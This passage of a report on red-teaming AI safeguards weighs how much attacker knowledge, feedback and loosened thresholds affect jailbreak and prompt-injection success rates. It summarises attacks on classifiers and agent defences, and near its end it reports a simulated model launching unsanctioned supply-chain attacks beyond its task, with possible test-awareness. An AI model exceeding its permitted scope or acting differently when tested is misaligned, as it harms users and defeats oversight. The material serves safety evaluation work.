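Knowledge of the defence may not explain this difference, because an attacker who can see the results and try again can gain as much without it. Nasr and colleagues also ran their automated search, which allowed up to 800 attempts, against models with no added defence. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate rose from 30% with the fixed attack to 100% with the search.

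One of the 12 defences, MELON, allows a much better comparison. It runs an agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless substitute. If the agent takes the same actions both times, MELON flags it as following instructions in the material it read. The defence assumes that attackers don't know about the substitute request.

| Attack on Llama 3.3 70B protected by MELON | Success rate |
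|---|---|
| Fixed attack | 23% |
| Automated search without knowledge of MELON | 76% |
| Automated search with full knowledge of MELON | 95% |

The search accounted for 53 of the 72 percentage points gained, and knowledge for the other 19. MELON relies on a secret, so knowledge may matter more here than for most defences. The 19 points could still be important, because the share of attacks that failed dropped from 24% to 5%. But a developer who needs to keep dangerous information from everyone would have to abandon this defence even if only 76% of attacks succeeded.

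The 19 points in this comparison amount to about 15 scenarios, since Nasr and colleagues used 80 for this kind of test, and they say results vary a lot from one run of the search to the next. Success rates also don't show how much work the knowledge saved. An informed attacker might need a tenth as many attempts as an uninformed one in the scenarios where both succeed, but they would score the same on those scenarios.

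Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which defences it had, or whether it had any. As a group, they beat every challenge, including the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of those 29, and the best individual who tried them all succeeded in 75%.

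A crowd without inside information therefore did better than a search program that had some, which supports the earlier point that crowds bring a wider range of ideas. Inside information might still have helped the crowd, but nobody tested this by giving the same crowd a description of the defences.

The competition results also hint at when not knowing about a defence hinders attackers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with a filter called PromptGuard on, so not knowing about the filter can't have hurt participants much. But when MELON protected Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, the success rate fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. Participants may have needed nearly 30 times as many attempts because they faced a method they didn't know about. However, MELON made much less difference on GPT-5, and each of these comparisons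 uses a single scenario.

Nasr and colleagues still recommend telling human testers about every defence. They wanted to know whether a defence could withstand the strongest attacker, and they say they weren't measuring how hard each one was to break. Their study is good evidence that the defences were weak, but it can't be used to estimate by what factor knowing about a defence reduces the effort needed to break it.

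### Attackers with complete access

The effect looks much larger when attackers have a copy of the whole system. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of a jailbreak. Their attacker had the model's weights, its gradients and the detector, and optimised each jailbreak to get past that detector.

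| Detector on Llama 2 7B | Caught, with the ordinary attack | Caught, with the attack designed for that detector |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% |
| Zhang and colleagues' own detector | 95% | 76% |

Jailbreaks that escape a detector don't always get a harmful answer, so Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also counted how often an attack did both. Against the four older detectors, attacks did both in 60% of cases on average with Llama 2 and 88% with another small model, Vicuna. Against the researchers' own detector, the rates were 17% with Llama 2 and 13% with Vicuna.

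Their detector may be less robust than it appears from these numbers. It compares a request with its nearest neighbours by rank, and an attacker can't get a usable gradient from ranks, so the researchers had to attack a smoother approximation. A stronger attack might get past the detector, just as Athalye and colleagues got past image defences that obstructed gradients.

For the older detectors, the drop is too large to dismiss. But a tester who reads a document about a classifier doesn't get its gradients, and neither does a user of a commercial chatbot. The results show what could happen if somebody stole the whole system or a developer published it, not what a developer gives away by sharing its policy text.

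According to the *State of Jailbreaks* talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, but this figure also doesn't separate the effect of knowledge from that of weaker safeguards. People who download a model get its weights, and they avoid account bans and any classifiers the developer would have run on its own servers. Knowledge could therefore account for most of the difference or hardly any of it.

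### Web agents and defences that already fail

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the kind of information a developer might put in a document. They attacked AI agents that use websites on a person's behalf. The uninformed attacker used one fixed web page and knew nothing about the defence. The informed attacker had a written description of how the defence worked, but not its code or weights. It also had up to ten attempts, with feedback after each.

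Knowing about the defences raised attackers' average success rate from about 81% to 92% across 11 defences for agents that read a page's code as well as its picture. For agents that see only the picture, the average rose from about 78% to 92% across ten defences. These increases are small because most of the defences had already failed against the uninformed attacker, and three of them never raised an alarm.

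Even with those three defences, the informed attacker did 5 to 7 points better against agents that read page code. Since the defences hadn't stopped anything, most of that gain presumably came from having more chances to fool the agent. The gain is therefore a rough estimate of how much ten attempts helped by themselves.

Against a defence called SnapGuard, the attacker's success rate rose from 16% to 81%, a much larger increase than extra attempts produced elsewhere. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from one simple check, and the feedback included that check's measurements. An attacker who knew about the check could target it directly. But an attacker with only the measurements might have learned to do the same within ten attempts, so even here it's unclear whether the description of the defence or the feedback mattered more.

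A new attack idea can help a tester more than a description of the defence. WARD, a detector tested in two sizes, stopped every attack from an older benchmark when it protected agents that read page code. The uninformed attacker's new pages succeeded against it 87–89% of the time. Giving the attacker the description, the feedback and the extra attempts raised the rate only to 92–95%.

The informed attacker's successful pages also worked on other agents. Their average success rates were between 84% and 95% against two different models with the same defences. An attacker who has never seen a description of a defence can therefore benefit from the work of someone who has.

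### Breaking strong classifiers without inside information

Most of the defences in these studies were weak, and inside information can't help much with a safeguard that anyone can beat. Inside information might matter more for the best commercial classifiers, which have withstood thousands of hours of human testing.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) describes an automated attack on two safeguards, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. The attack's only feedback from each request is whether the classifier flagged it. It doesn't use scores, gradients, or jailbreaks that people had found for those classifiers. It still produced universal jailbreaks for both.

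Graders checked the resulting answers for specific technical details. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the average score on Anthropic's system rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with basic extra prompting. On OpenAI's classifier, it reached 75.6%. The attack on Anthropic's system took about 660,000 requests and cost about $330, while the attack on OpenAI's took about 800,000 and cost about $210.

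This is the best evidence that inside information isn't necessary, even against strong safeguards. Bleichenbacher's attack on web encryption also worked from yes-or-no answers and needed a similar number of messages.

But UK AISI's accounts were exempt from bans. As a hypothetical example, if the classifier flagged half of the 660,000 requests and the developer banned each account after 100 flags, an outsider would need 3,300 accounts. Those would probably cost much more than the $330. The prices also exclude months of development. A researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help.

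Davies and colleagues work at UK AISI, which had received details of both companies' safeguards the year before, so they weren't ordinary outsiders either. Their attack uses none of those details, but nobody knows whether they would have thought of it without that experience.

Testers seem able to make up for some missing information by sending more requests. A tester who can't see classifier scores, for example, must send more requests to measure progress another way. The scores are therefore most valuable to a tester who can't send many requests. If the developer also exempts that tester from bans, the tester can send more requests, and the scores may save time without making any new attack possible.

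UK AISI recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because judging each request separately makes this kind of attack hard to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI have added protections against such attacks. If those protections work, attackers will get fewer attempts, and inside information will help them more than it did in this experiment.

### An experiment with matched teams

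Every comparison here except MELON's also gave the better-informed attacker another advantage, such as feedback, more attempts, more computing power or a copy of the weights. The attacker in the MELON comparison was a search program, which may use a document very differently from the way a person would. A developer would have to run an experiment to find out how much knowledge of the safeguards helps human testers.

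An experiment could start by giving testers a qualifying task and pairing those with similar results. A coin toss would decide which member of each pair gets documents about the safeguards. Both would then work alone on the same system, with the same deadline, request limit, computing budget and rules on bans. They would earn the same bonus for a universal jailbreak, so that the uninformed testers have no reason to give up early.

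To measure the effect of feedback separately from that of the documents, the developer could split testers into four groups and give them nothing extra, the documents, the classifier scores, or both. The documents might help only testers who can also see the scores, which would matter a lot for deciding what to keep secret.

The developer also has to keep the safeguards unchanged until all the testers have finished. OpenAI repaired its safeguards throughout the 2025 tests, which was good for security but makes it impossible to compare an attack in May with one in August. An experiment could use a copy of the system before its release, so that delaying repairs wouldn't endanger anyone.

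The experiment would mainly measure how long each tester takes to find a first universal jailbreak. If each group finds them at a constant rate, the effort multiplier for those documents is the informed group's rate divided by the uninformed group's rate. With d successes in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from the estimated multiplier divided by e^(1.96√(2/d)) to the estimate multiplied by that factor. With 16 successes in each group, the factor is almost exactly 2, so if the estimate were 10, the true multiplier would probably be between 5 and 20.

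This takes a manageable amount of work for a safeguard that testers can break in a day. If informed testers need seven hours on average and uninformed ones need 70, then 16 successes in each group would take about 1,230 hours, or about a month's work for seven people. Finding enough testers might be harder. Each success should come from a different tester, because a second jailbreak is usually easier than the first, so the experiment needs at least 32 skilled testers. They will also vary in ability more than the formula assumes, which widens the interval.

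The developer could reduce that variation by having each tester attack two unrelated systems, one with documents and one without. The systems should come from different companies, because testers can't forget what they read about one system when they attack the other.

The same experiment would take too long for a very strong safeguard. If informed testers need 1,000 hours per jailbreak and uninformed ones need 10,000, it would take 176,000 hours. Developers can therefore measure the multiplier only for safeguards that testers break fairly quickly, and it may be different for the strongest safeguards, which matter most.

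Whoever runs the experiment should agree in advance to publish the result. OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors require them to get its approval before publishing. The company says it checks for confidentiality and accuracy, but any developer would be embarrassed by a result showing that its safeguards had worked mainly because they were secret.

### Whether documents narrow the search

Documents could also make testers worse at finding flaws that the safeguards' designers missed. If a document lists five kinds of attack and explains how the safeguards stop each one, testers may spend their time on those five and miss a sixth. Anthropic says its documents saved testers from "searching blindly", but people who search blindly sometimes look in places that an expert would skip.

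CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows how this could happen. When CAISI found the two flaws, it at first thought other security measures in the product's design would stop attackers from using them. Further analysis showed that attackers could use them anyway. Knowing about those measures nearly led good testers to dismiss a serious problem, and a team with less time might have done so.

UK AISI's testers had OpenAI's internal policy and design details, and they still found routes that avoided moderation altogether. OpenAI presumably hadn't listed these routes as weaknesses. The testers found them by trying the complete product, so giving testers documents doesn't seem to do much harm if they also have time to use the system as a customer would.

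The matched teams could also settle this if each group kept a list of the flaws it found. Suppose the informed group finds 12 flaws and the uninformed group finds 8, with 4 on both lists, so that together they have found 16. The informed group found half of the uninformed group's flaws, so if the two searches were independent, it probably found about half of all the flaws. That makes about 24 in total, with about 8 still undiscovered.

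If the documents steer informed testers away from certain areas, the searches aren't independent and the estimate of 24 will be too high. The developer could detect this, because the flaws that only uninformed testers found would cluster in parts of the system that the documents hardly mention.

Until somebody runs such an experiment, developers can let testers use the product for a few days and write down their ideas before they read any documents about the safeguards. Testers who then get the documents should still have to try the ideas that the documents make look hopeless.

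## Whether results from weakened safeguards hold for the deployed system

Testers who have read a safeguard's rules still attack the same safeguard that will be deployed. But if the developer loosens part of it or switches off a layer, testers attack a different system, and the developer has to work out what their results mean for the deployed one. Some results logically must apply to it, while others apply only under assumptions that may be wrong.

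### What a loosened threshold guarantees

In the earlier example, the deployed threshold is 0.5 and the developer raises it to 0.8 for a test. Any attempt that the classifier blocks in the test scores at least 0.8, so the deployed system would block it too.

Successes don't carry over in the same way, as the request that scored 0.7 showed. If testers report 20 successes, the developer has to check each request's score to find out how many would have worked on real users' accounts.

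This guarantee covers individual attempts, but testers choose each attempt based on earlier results. Suppose a tester has 100 attempts, and the tenth gets through the weakened safeguards with a score of 0.75. The tester may spend the other 90 on variations that all score between 0.6 and 0.8. Against the deployed system, the tenth attempt would have failed, and the tester might have moved on to another idea that eventually scored 0.3. In that case, the looser test would have produced many successes but missed the only one that would also work against the deployed system.

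Adaptation doesn't matter in one case, when testers see only whether each attempt passed and nothing passes at the loosened threshold of 0.8. Nothing they tried would have passed at the deployed threshold of 0.5 either, so they would have seen the same refusals and had no reason to try anything different. The result therefore holds for the deployed system, at least for those testers and that amount of time.

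Even this assumes that the same attempt always gets the same score. A model usually words its answer differently each time, so an output classifier might score two answers to the same request at 0.85 and 0.45. Testers would have to repeat promising attempts to see how much their scores vary.

Some attempts also succeed only partly. The output classifier in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* scores an answer as the assistant writes it and stops the answer once the score passes a threshold, by which time the user may have read half of it. If the test uses a looser threshold, the classifier stops the same answer later or not at all, so the test can overstate, but not understate, how much that answer would reveal in deployment.

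### Extrapolating from loose thresholds

Developers can also loosen a threshold until testers succeed often enough to measure, then use the results to estimate the success rate at the deployed threshold. Suppose testers succeed 80 times per 1,000 attempts at a threshold of 0.9, 20 times at 0.8 and 5 times at 0.7. Successes fall by a factor of four each time the threshold tightens by 0.1. If this continues, testers will succeed 1.25 times per 1,000 attempts at 0.6, and about 0.3 times at the deployed threshold of 0.5.

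A direct test at 0.5 would be much less informative. At a rate of 0.3 successes per 1,000 attempts, there is a 73% chance that 1,000 attempts produce no successes, in which case the developer couldn't tell this rate from zero.

However, the forecast fails if the classifier has a blind spot. Suppose two of every 1,000 attempts use a disguise that the classifier never learned to recognise, and these attempts always score about 0.1. Tightening the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 would still let them through.

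| Threshold | Successes per 1,000 if the pattern continues | Successes per 1,000 if two attempts always score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | about 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | about 2.1 |

The two columns are identical for every threshold that the developer tested, but the real rate at 0.5 is about seven times the forecast.

In this example, the developer could find the problem by checking the scores of the five attempts that passed at 0.7. If two of them scored 0.1, the forecast is wrong. But if the disguise appears only once in 100,000 attempts, the test will probably miss it. After launch, the first attacker who finds it can use it every time and tell other people, so its rarity in the test provides little protection.

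The forecast is also very sensitive to luck. With so few successes, the testers could easily have got 2 or 8 at a threshold of 0.7 instead of 5. If the developer extrapolates from the last two thresholds, 2 successes give a forecast of 0.02 per 1,000 at the deployed threshold, while 8 give about 1.3, which is 64 times as high.

Real systems often have more than one threshold to loosen. Anthropic tried many combinations of thresholds for its input and output classifiers, then chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping refusals of harmless requests within fixed limits. A developer who loosens only the input classifier may find that successful attacks fall by a factor of four with each step back toward the deployed threshold, but the output classifier may show a completely different pattern.

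### Accelerated life testing

Engineers have a similar problem when they want to know whether a computer chip will last ten years. They can't wait ten years, so they run chips in a hot oven until some fail, then calculate how long the chips would have lasted at a normal temperature. This is called accelerated life testing.

For failures caused by chemical reactions, engineers often use the Arrhenius equation, which describes how reactions speed up with heat. The acceleration factor is e^[(E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)], where T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ is the oven temperature, both in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the energy needed to start the reaction. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125°C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55°C, so six weeks in the oven equal nearly nine years of use at 55°C.

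The factor of 78 plays the same role as the effort multiplier in a red-team test, but engineers have better evidence for it. They can measure E by testing at several temperatures, and they can take failed chips apart to see whether heat caused the same kind of damage as ordinary use. They don't count failures that would never happen in a phone, such as a plastic part melting in the oven.

Developers have no comparable law for classifier thresholds, and the factor of four in the example is only a pattern in three numbers. A developer can examine successful jailbreaks, as an engineer examines broken chips, and throw out those that depended on the looser setting. But this doesn't reveal the kinds of failure that the test never produced. Engineers who test a chip in a dry oven won't learn that moisture destroys it. Similarly, loosening the threshold doesn't help testers think of a disguise that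 already scores 0.1.

Another difference is that a chip engineer can assume next year's chips will meet much the same conditions as this year's, whereas attackers look for whatever the test missed.

### Forecasting from near misses

Developers can also extrapolate without weakening any safeguards. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how close a model came to giving a harmful answer, then used those measurements to estimate what would happen if it received many more requests.

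Jones and colleagues' method relies on models sometimes responding differently to the same request. A model may refuse a request 9,999 times and answer it once. They call the chance of getting the harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. In an ordinary test, a developer sends the request once and records a refusal, but a developer who knows the probability can tell whether the request has a small chance of working or almost none.

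They then look at the most effective requests in the sample. In an invented example, the best of 10 requests works one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the best of 100 works one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

| Number of requests | Exponent | How often the best request works |
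|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 10,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |
| 100,000 | 1.19 | about 1 in 15 |

A developer who tested only 100 of these requests would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers. But among 100,000 requests, at least one would work often enough for a patient attacker to get a harmful answer within an hour.

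In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. This method is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as the worst flood in a century. It therefore has more support than the threshold example, but the theory doesn't guarantee that ten requests are enough to show the pattern.

They tested it on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how likely the most effective request among 10,000 to 90,000 was to succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous mistake because a developer would feel safer than it should.

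The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by an average factor of more than 3,000. A developer could use this method to notice that a system will probably fail at scale, but shouldn't rely on a single forecast to conclude that it won't.

Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses harmful answers with different wording. The forecasts also did well in a smaller experiment with complete answers, where they were correct in 75% of cases about whether any request would work more than half the time.

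This forecasting method is harder to apply to a red team, because Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, and their simulated attackers didn't adapt. They note that real attackers may. They also forecast a model's answers, but not whether a classifier would stop them.

Developers could still measure near misses while keeping the classifier's deployed threshold. They could record the score of each blocked request, which shows how close it came to passing, and let the assistant write an answer that only they see, to find out whether it would have been dangerous. This would give them the data for an extrapolation like the one above, though the forecast would still miss blind spots. Testers would get the same refusals as an attacker, so they would search in the same way, and no tester would receive a harmful answer that the deployed system would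 have stopped.

### Testing one layer at a time

When a developer switches off whole layers of safeguards, as OpenAI did for some of UK AISI's tests, it has to combine results from separate layers to estimate how well the complete system resists attacks.

Suppose the input classifier alone lets through 2% of attempts and the output classifier alone lets through 5%. If their errors are independent, then out of 10,000 attempts, 200 get past the first classifier and 10 of those get past the second, which is 0.1% of all attempts.

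But if every attempt that gets past the input classifier also gets past the output classifier, all 200 (2%) succeed and the output classifier adds no protection. The developer would measure the same 2% and 5% in both cases, even though attacks would succeed 20 times as often in the second.

There are good reasons to expect both layers to miss some of the same attacks. In the first Constitutional Classifiers system, Anthropic built both classifiers from the same underlying model as the assistant and trained them using the same written rules. Both layers might miss a dangerous request if the rules left out its topic or the underlying model couldn't understand how it was disguised.

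The developer can measure the overlap by sending the second layer the attempts that got past the first. Anthropic did something like this with a random tenth of the prompts from its red-teaming program. It counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail that a helpful-only model would typically give.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
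| With refusal training | about 14% |
| With refusal training and the input classifier | 2% |
| With refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Adding the output classifier cut successful attacks by a factor of four. The classifier might have stopped a much larger share of attacks if tested alone, because the other layers already stop many of the attacks it would catch.

Removing the refusal training would be a mistake, even though it seems to have almost no effect in this table. The testers wrote these prompts for a system that had refusal training, so they had already tried to get around it. Attackers would likewise probably change their prompts if Anthropic removed the input classifier, and the success rate would no longer be 14%.

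Testing layers separately can also make a system look weaker than it is. Anthropic trained the input classifier partly to stop requests designed to get around the output classifier. If Anthropic had switched off the input classifier, testers could have found many ways past the output classifier that would never work in the complete system.

Some flaws appear only when the safeguard layers run together. One tester in Anthropic's program seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let users receive up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after the output classifier had flagged the answer. The classifier had worked correctly, so testing it alone wouldn't have revealed the problem.

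### Testing stricter safeguards than users will meet

Anthropic's red-teaming program also shows the opposite error, testing safeguards stricter than a product could use. Anthropic invited 405 people to the first Constitutional Classifiers trial, and about 183 actively took part, working an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). To win the full $15,000 bounty, a tester needed a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions.

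The testers knew how the system was built, and for most of the program they could resubmit after learning which answers had enough detail. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of a helpful-only model's answers. No tester got the system to answer more than six questions in detail similar to that model's.

This is an impressive result, but the system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic acknowledges that it had put robustness first and that this refusal rate was impractical.

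With a stricter threshold, the guarantee described earlier is reversed.

| Threshold in the test | If the classifier blocks an attempt in the test | If an attempt passes in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Looser than in deployment | It would also block it in deployment | It might block it in deployment |
| Stricter than in deployment | It might let it through in deployment | It would also let it through in deployment |

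Almost all attempts in the first trial failed, but an attack that fails against stricter safeguards may still succeed against the deployed ones. For a safety case, Clymer and colleagues require the tested safeguards to be a "conservative proxy" for the deployed ones, apart from any that the developer evaluates separately, such as account bans. A prototype that refuses almost half of all traffic doesn't meet that requirement.

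Anthropic then improved the classifiers. With the rules from the first trial, the new version refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, and with rules covering only chemical weapons, it added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. It also stopped more of the old attacks than the prototype had, so refusing fewer harmless requests didn't necessarily make it weaker. But Anthropic notes that the testers hadn't designed those attacks to beat the new version.

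By contrast, a later public trial of a revised version produced the only fully successful attack that UK AISI counts in more than 3,700 hours.

One success is too little evidence to conclude that the revised version was easier to break. If both versions were equally hard to break and there was going to be one success across the two trials, the hours spent on each gave a 44% chance that it would come in the second. The first trial was also compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, more than twice the rate in the second. The difference between the trials may be due to luck. Still, a developer who relied on the first trial to claim that the public couldn't find a universal jailbreak would have been wrong.

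Anthropic has since built a successor, which it describes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) as production-grade. UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI attacked various versions of it. Because classifiers change often, a developer should publish the refusal rates of both the version that testers attacked and the version it released, so that readers could see whether the two were roughly comparable.

### GPT-6 Astra without its cyber classifiers

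In September 2026, UK AISI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack software outside its task, as some models had done in earlier tests. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), OpenAI designed the model's cyber classifiers to block such behaviour, so UK AISI turned them off completely to see what Astra would attempt without intervention. Language models simulated everything that Astra interacted with, so no real system was at risk.

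Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, though it faced fewer tests.

The 29.2% is the rate without the classifiers, so it doesn't apply to the public version, which has them. To estimate the public version's rate, UK AISI would also need to know what share of these attacks the classifiers miss. If Astra otherwise behaves the same, the rate would be about 2.9% if the classifiers miss 10% of attacks and about 0.3% if they miss 1%. The ranking of the models could change too. If Astra's classifiers missed 1% of attacks and Sol's missed 10%, the public version of Astra would complete an attack in about 0.3% of runs and the public version of Sol in about 0.6%.

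Even these calculations assume that an agent gives up when a classifier blocks it. The agent may try another route, as a human tester would. But a supply-chain attack takes many steps, and each gives the classifiers another chance to detect it. Only a test with the classifiers on would show which effect is larger.

Besides the classifiers, the clarity of the instructions affected the attack rate. In *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, Constantin (2026) reports that complete attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49 when the institute told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds. These runs used the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack. A customer who gives clear instructions may therefore see far fewer attacks than 29.2% suggests, even without classifiers.

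Astra also often asked for permission, and an automatic reply always told it to use its best judgement. In a real company, a person might have said no. The institute considers the main limitation of its test to be that Astra may have recognised the simulation and acted differently, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). This could have made the rate either too high or too low.

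OpenAI reports the opposite order in its safety overview. In its own tests, Astra generally broke security and safety rules less readily than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings could be correct, because UK AISI looked for one kind of violation already seen in real incidents, while OpenAI summarised many kinds. OpenAI also warns in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

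The institute's figure is more useful for deciding how much OpenAI must rely on its safeguards. OpenAI says that a model with Astra's cyber abilities needs safeguards against both malicious users and its own unauthorised actions. If Astra had never attacked anything with its classifiers off, OpenAI could have relied partly on the model not to attack. Although the 29.2% figure comes from a simulation, it means OpenAI needs the classifiers or some other barrier to work.

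In December 2026, UK AISI reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* that it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards and that the results don't reflect performance in public deployment. Both models took over a simulated company network in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network had no human defenders and that a configuration error let the models start with better access than AISI intended.

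All of this made the task easier, so the Astra models' success might not carry over to a defended network or to the public versions. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is more likely to carry over. The model failed every time, even with its safeguards off and nobody defending the network, so it would probably also fail under harder conditions with the same tools and budget.

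## What safety conclusion each test result supports

The asymmetry between Sol's failure and Astra's success also applies to tests of safeguards. If testers fail with more help than any attacker would have, attackers will probably fail too. But if testers succeed, they may have succeeded only because of the help.

### Four possible results

Suppose a developer thinks its safeguards are equally likely to be adequate or inadequate, where "inadequate" means that real attackers could get past them. Suppose also that advantaged testers would break inadequate safeguards 95% of the time and adequate ones 40% of the time. Realistic testers would break inadequate safeguards 50% of the time, because they have much less time to look than attackers do. They would break adequate ones 2% of the time, by a fluke that no attacker would repeat.

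In this invented example, advantaged testers fail against 5% of inadequate safeguards and 60% of adequate ones. If they fail, the developer can update its estimate of the safeguards with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. If adequate and inadequate safeguards were equally likely before the test, the chance that the safeguards are inadequate is now 5/(5 + 60), or about 8%.

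| Testers | Result | What the developer can conclude | Chance that the safeguards are inadequate (50% before the test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | Fail | Attackers with less help would probably fail too | 8% |
| Advantaged | Succeed | The safeguards have a weakness, but attackers might never reach it | 70% |
| Realistic | Fail | This much effort wasn't enough, but more might be | 34% |
| Realistic | Succeed | Attackers can get through | 96% |

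A developer that wants to show its safeguards work should therefore prefer testers who have advantages over real attackers. Critics trying to show that those safeguards fail should prefer testers who face the same conditions as real attackers.

The 8% figure assumes that the advantaged testers try hard. If boredom makes them half as likely to break safeguards, whether adequate or inadequate, their failure leaves a 40% chance that the safeguards are inadequate, which is weaker evidence of safety than a realistic team's failure.

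FAR.AI's published standard has the same asymmetry. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report on its tests, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) write that a model that fails the Minimal Standard certainly lacks state-of-the-art security, while a model that meets it may still be insecure. They sent each model 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 that an experienced tester chose, all through the interface ordinary customers use. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subject areas.

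The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an estimated cost of $58 each, which a real attacker could clearly afford.

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a minimum cost for those models. They fixed every attack in advance and left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which they say can work particularly well against the strongest safeguards. The minimum therefore applies only to attackers who search the way they did.

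### What must be true for a clean result to count

In the imaginary safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer has to defend several claims about the test before using the results. One is that the tested safeguards are a conservative proxy for the deployed ones, and even a small difference between the two takes some work to justify.

A tester who finds a universal jailbreak could use it on every request before the next daily retraining, while a novice planning a weapon can use only a few answers a day. So during the test, the developer also retrains whenever a tester has extracted three answers. This makes the tested safeguards stricter than the deployed ones. The safety conclusion therefore holds only if experts are right that a novice gains nothing from a fourth answer in one day. If an attacker could use ten answers a day, the developer would have to let testers extract ten before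 retraining.

The developer also claims that its testers are, on average, more competent than individual novices, have comparable resources, and have good reasons to try. Apart from the usual retraining, it doesn't train the safeguards on the testers' attempts, because the safeguards might then work well only against these testers.

Testers' incentives matter because many testers would benefit if the tests found no problems. An employee with shares in the company makes money if the product launches, so Clymer and colleagues don't want testers to own shares. They would pay contractors a wage plus a bonus for increasing the estimated risk, and pay bounty hunters only for the harmful requests they get answered. They would also drop contractors who do much worse than the rest. This should discourage low effort, but it could also drive out a tester whose unusual idea takes weeks to produce results.

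A third claim is that the model behaves in the test as it will in deployment. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues supported this partly by saying that models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would now need newer evidence, because Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use.

All these claims compare testers with individual novices. For a larger set of possible attackers, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the red team should be "sufficiently competitive" at finding ways to cause harm. To argue that it is, a developer has to work out who the attackers might be, what resources they have and how motivated they are. The paper lists three advantages that could help a red team compete: private knowledge of the countermeasures, easier repetition of attacks, and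 help from AI.

The paper accepts that red teams will always miss something, so it asks developers testing for dangerous capabilities to show a margin of safety, for example by checking whether the model also fails at easier versions of a dangerous task. Developers can apply the same idea to safeguards. If testers fail even though they can see classifier scores, the safeguards have some margin against attackers who can't see them. If the testers didn't have the scores either, the developer can't tell from their failure whether the safeguards nearly failed too.

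### Three ways to score the answers

Clymer and colleagues describe three sets of rules for scoring the answers that testers extract, starting with the most realistic:

1. Testers don't know the right answers and pay a heavy penalty for every wrong one they submit. A novice who follows wrong instructions loses time too.
2. Testers don't know the right answers but can submit one every five minutes without a penalty. Clymer and colleagues use this in their main test.
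3. Testers know the right answers from the start and only have to get the system to produce them. The developer has to forbid them from pasting an answer into a request and asking the system to repeat it.

The first method is hard to keep realistic. In long-running tests, testers eventually get questions they have seen before. If the developer substitutes less dangerous questions, testers may find the answers online. The third method avoids both problems because everyone already knows the answers, but it makes the testers' job easier than an attacker's.

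A jailbreak that makes a model less accurate could hinder a novice much more than a tester who knows the right answers. Suppose it causes the model to get 10 more answers wrong out of 100, and each mistake would waste three days of a novice's laboratory time. The tester notices each mistake immediately and asks again. The novice would lose 30 days, but the tester's result would not include that delay.

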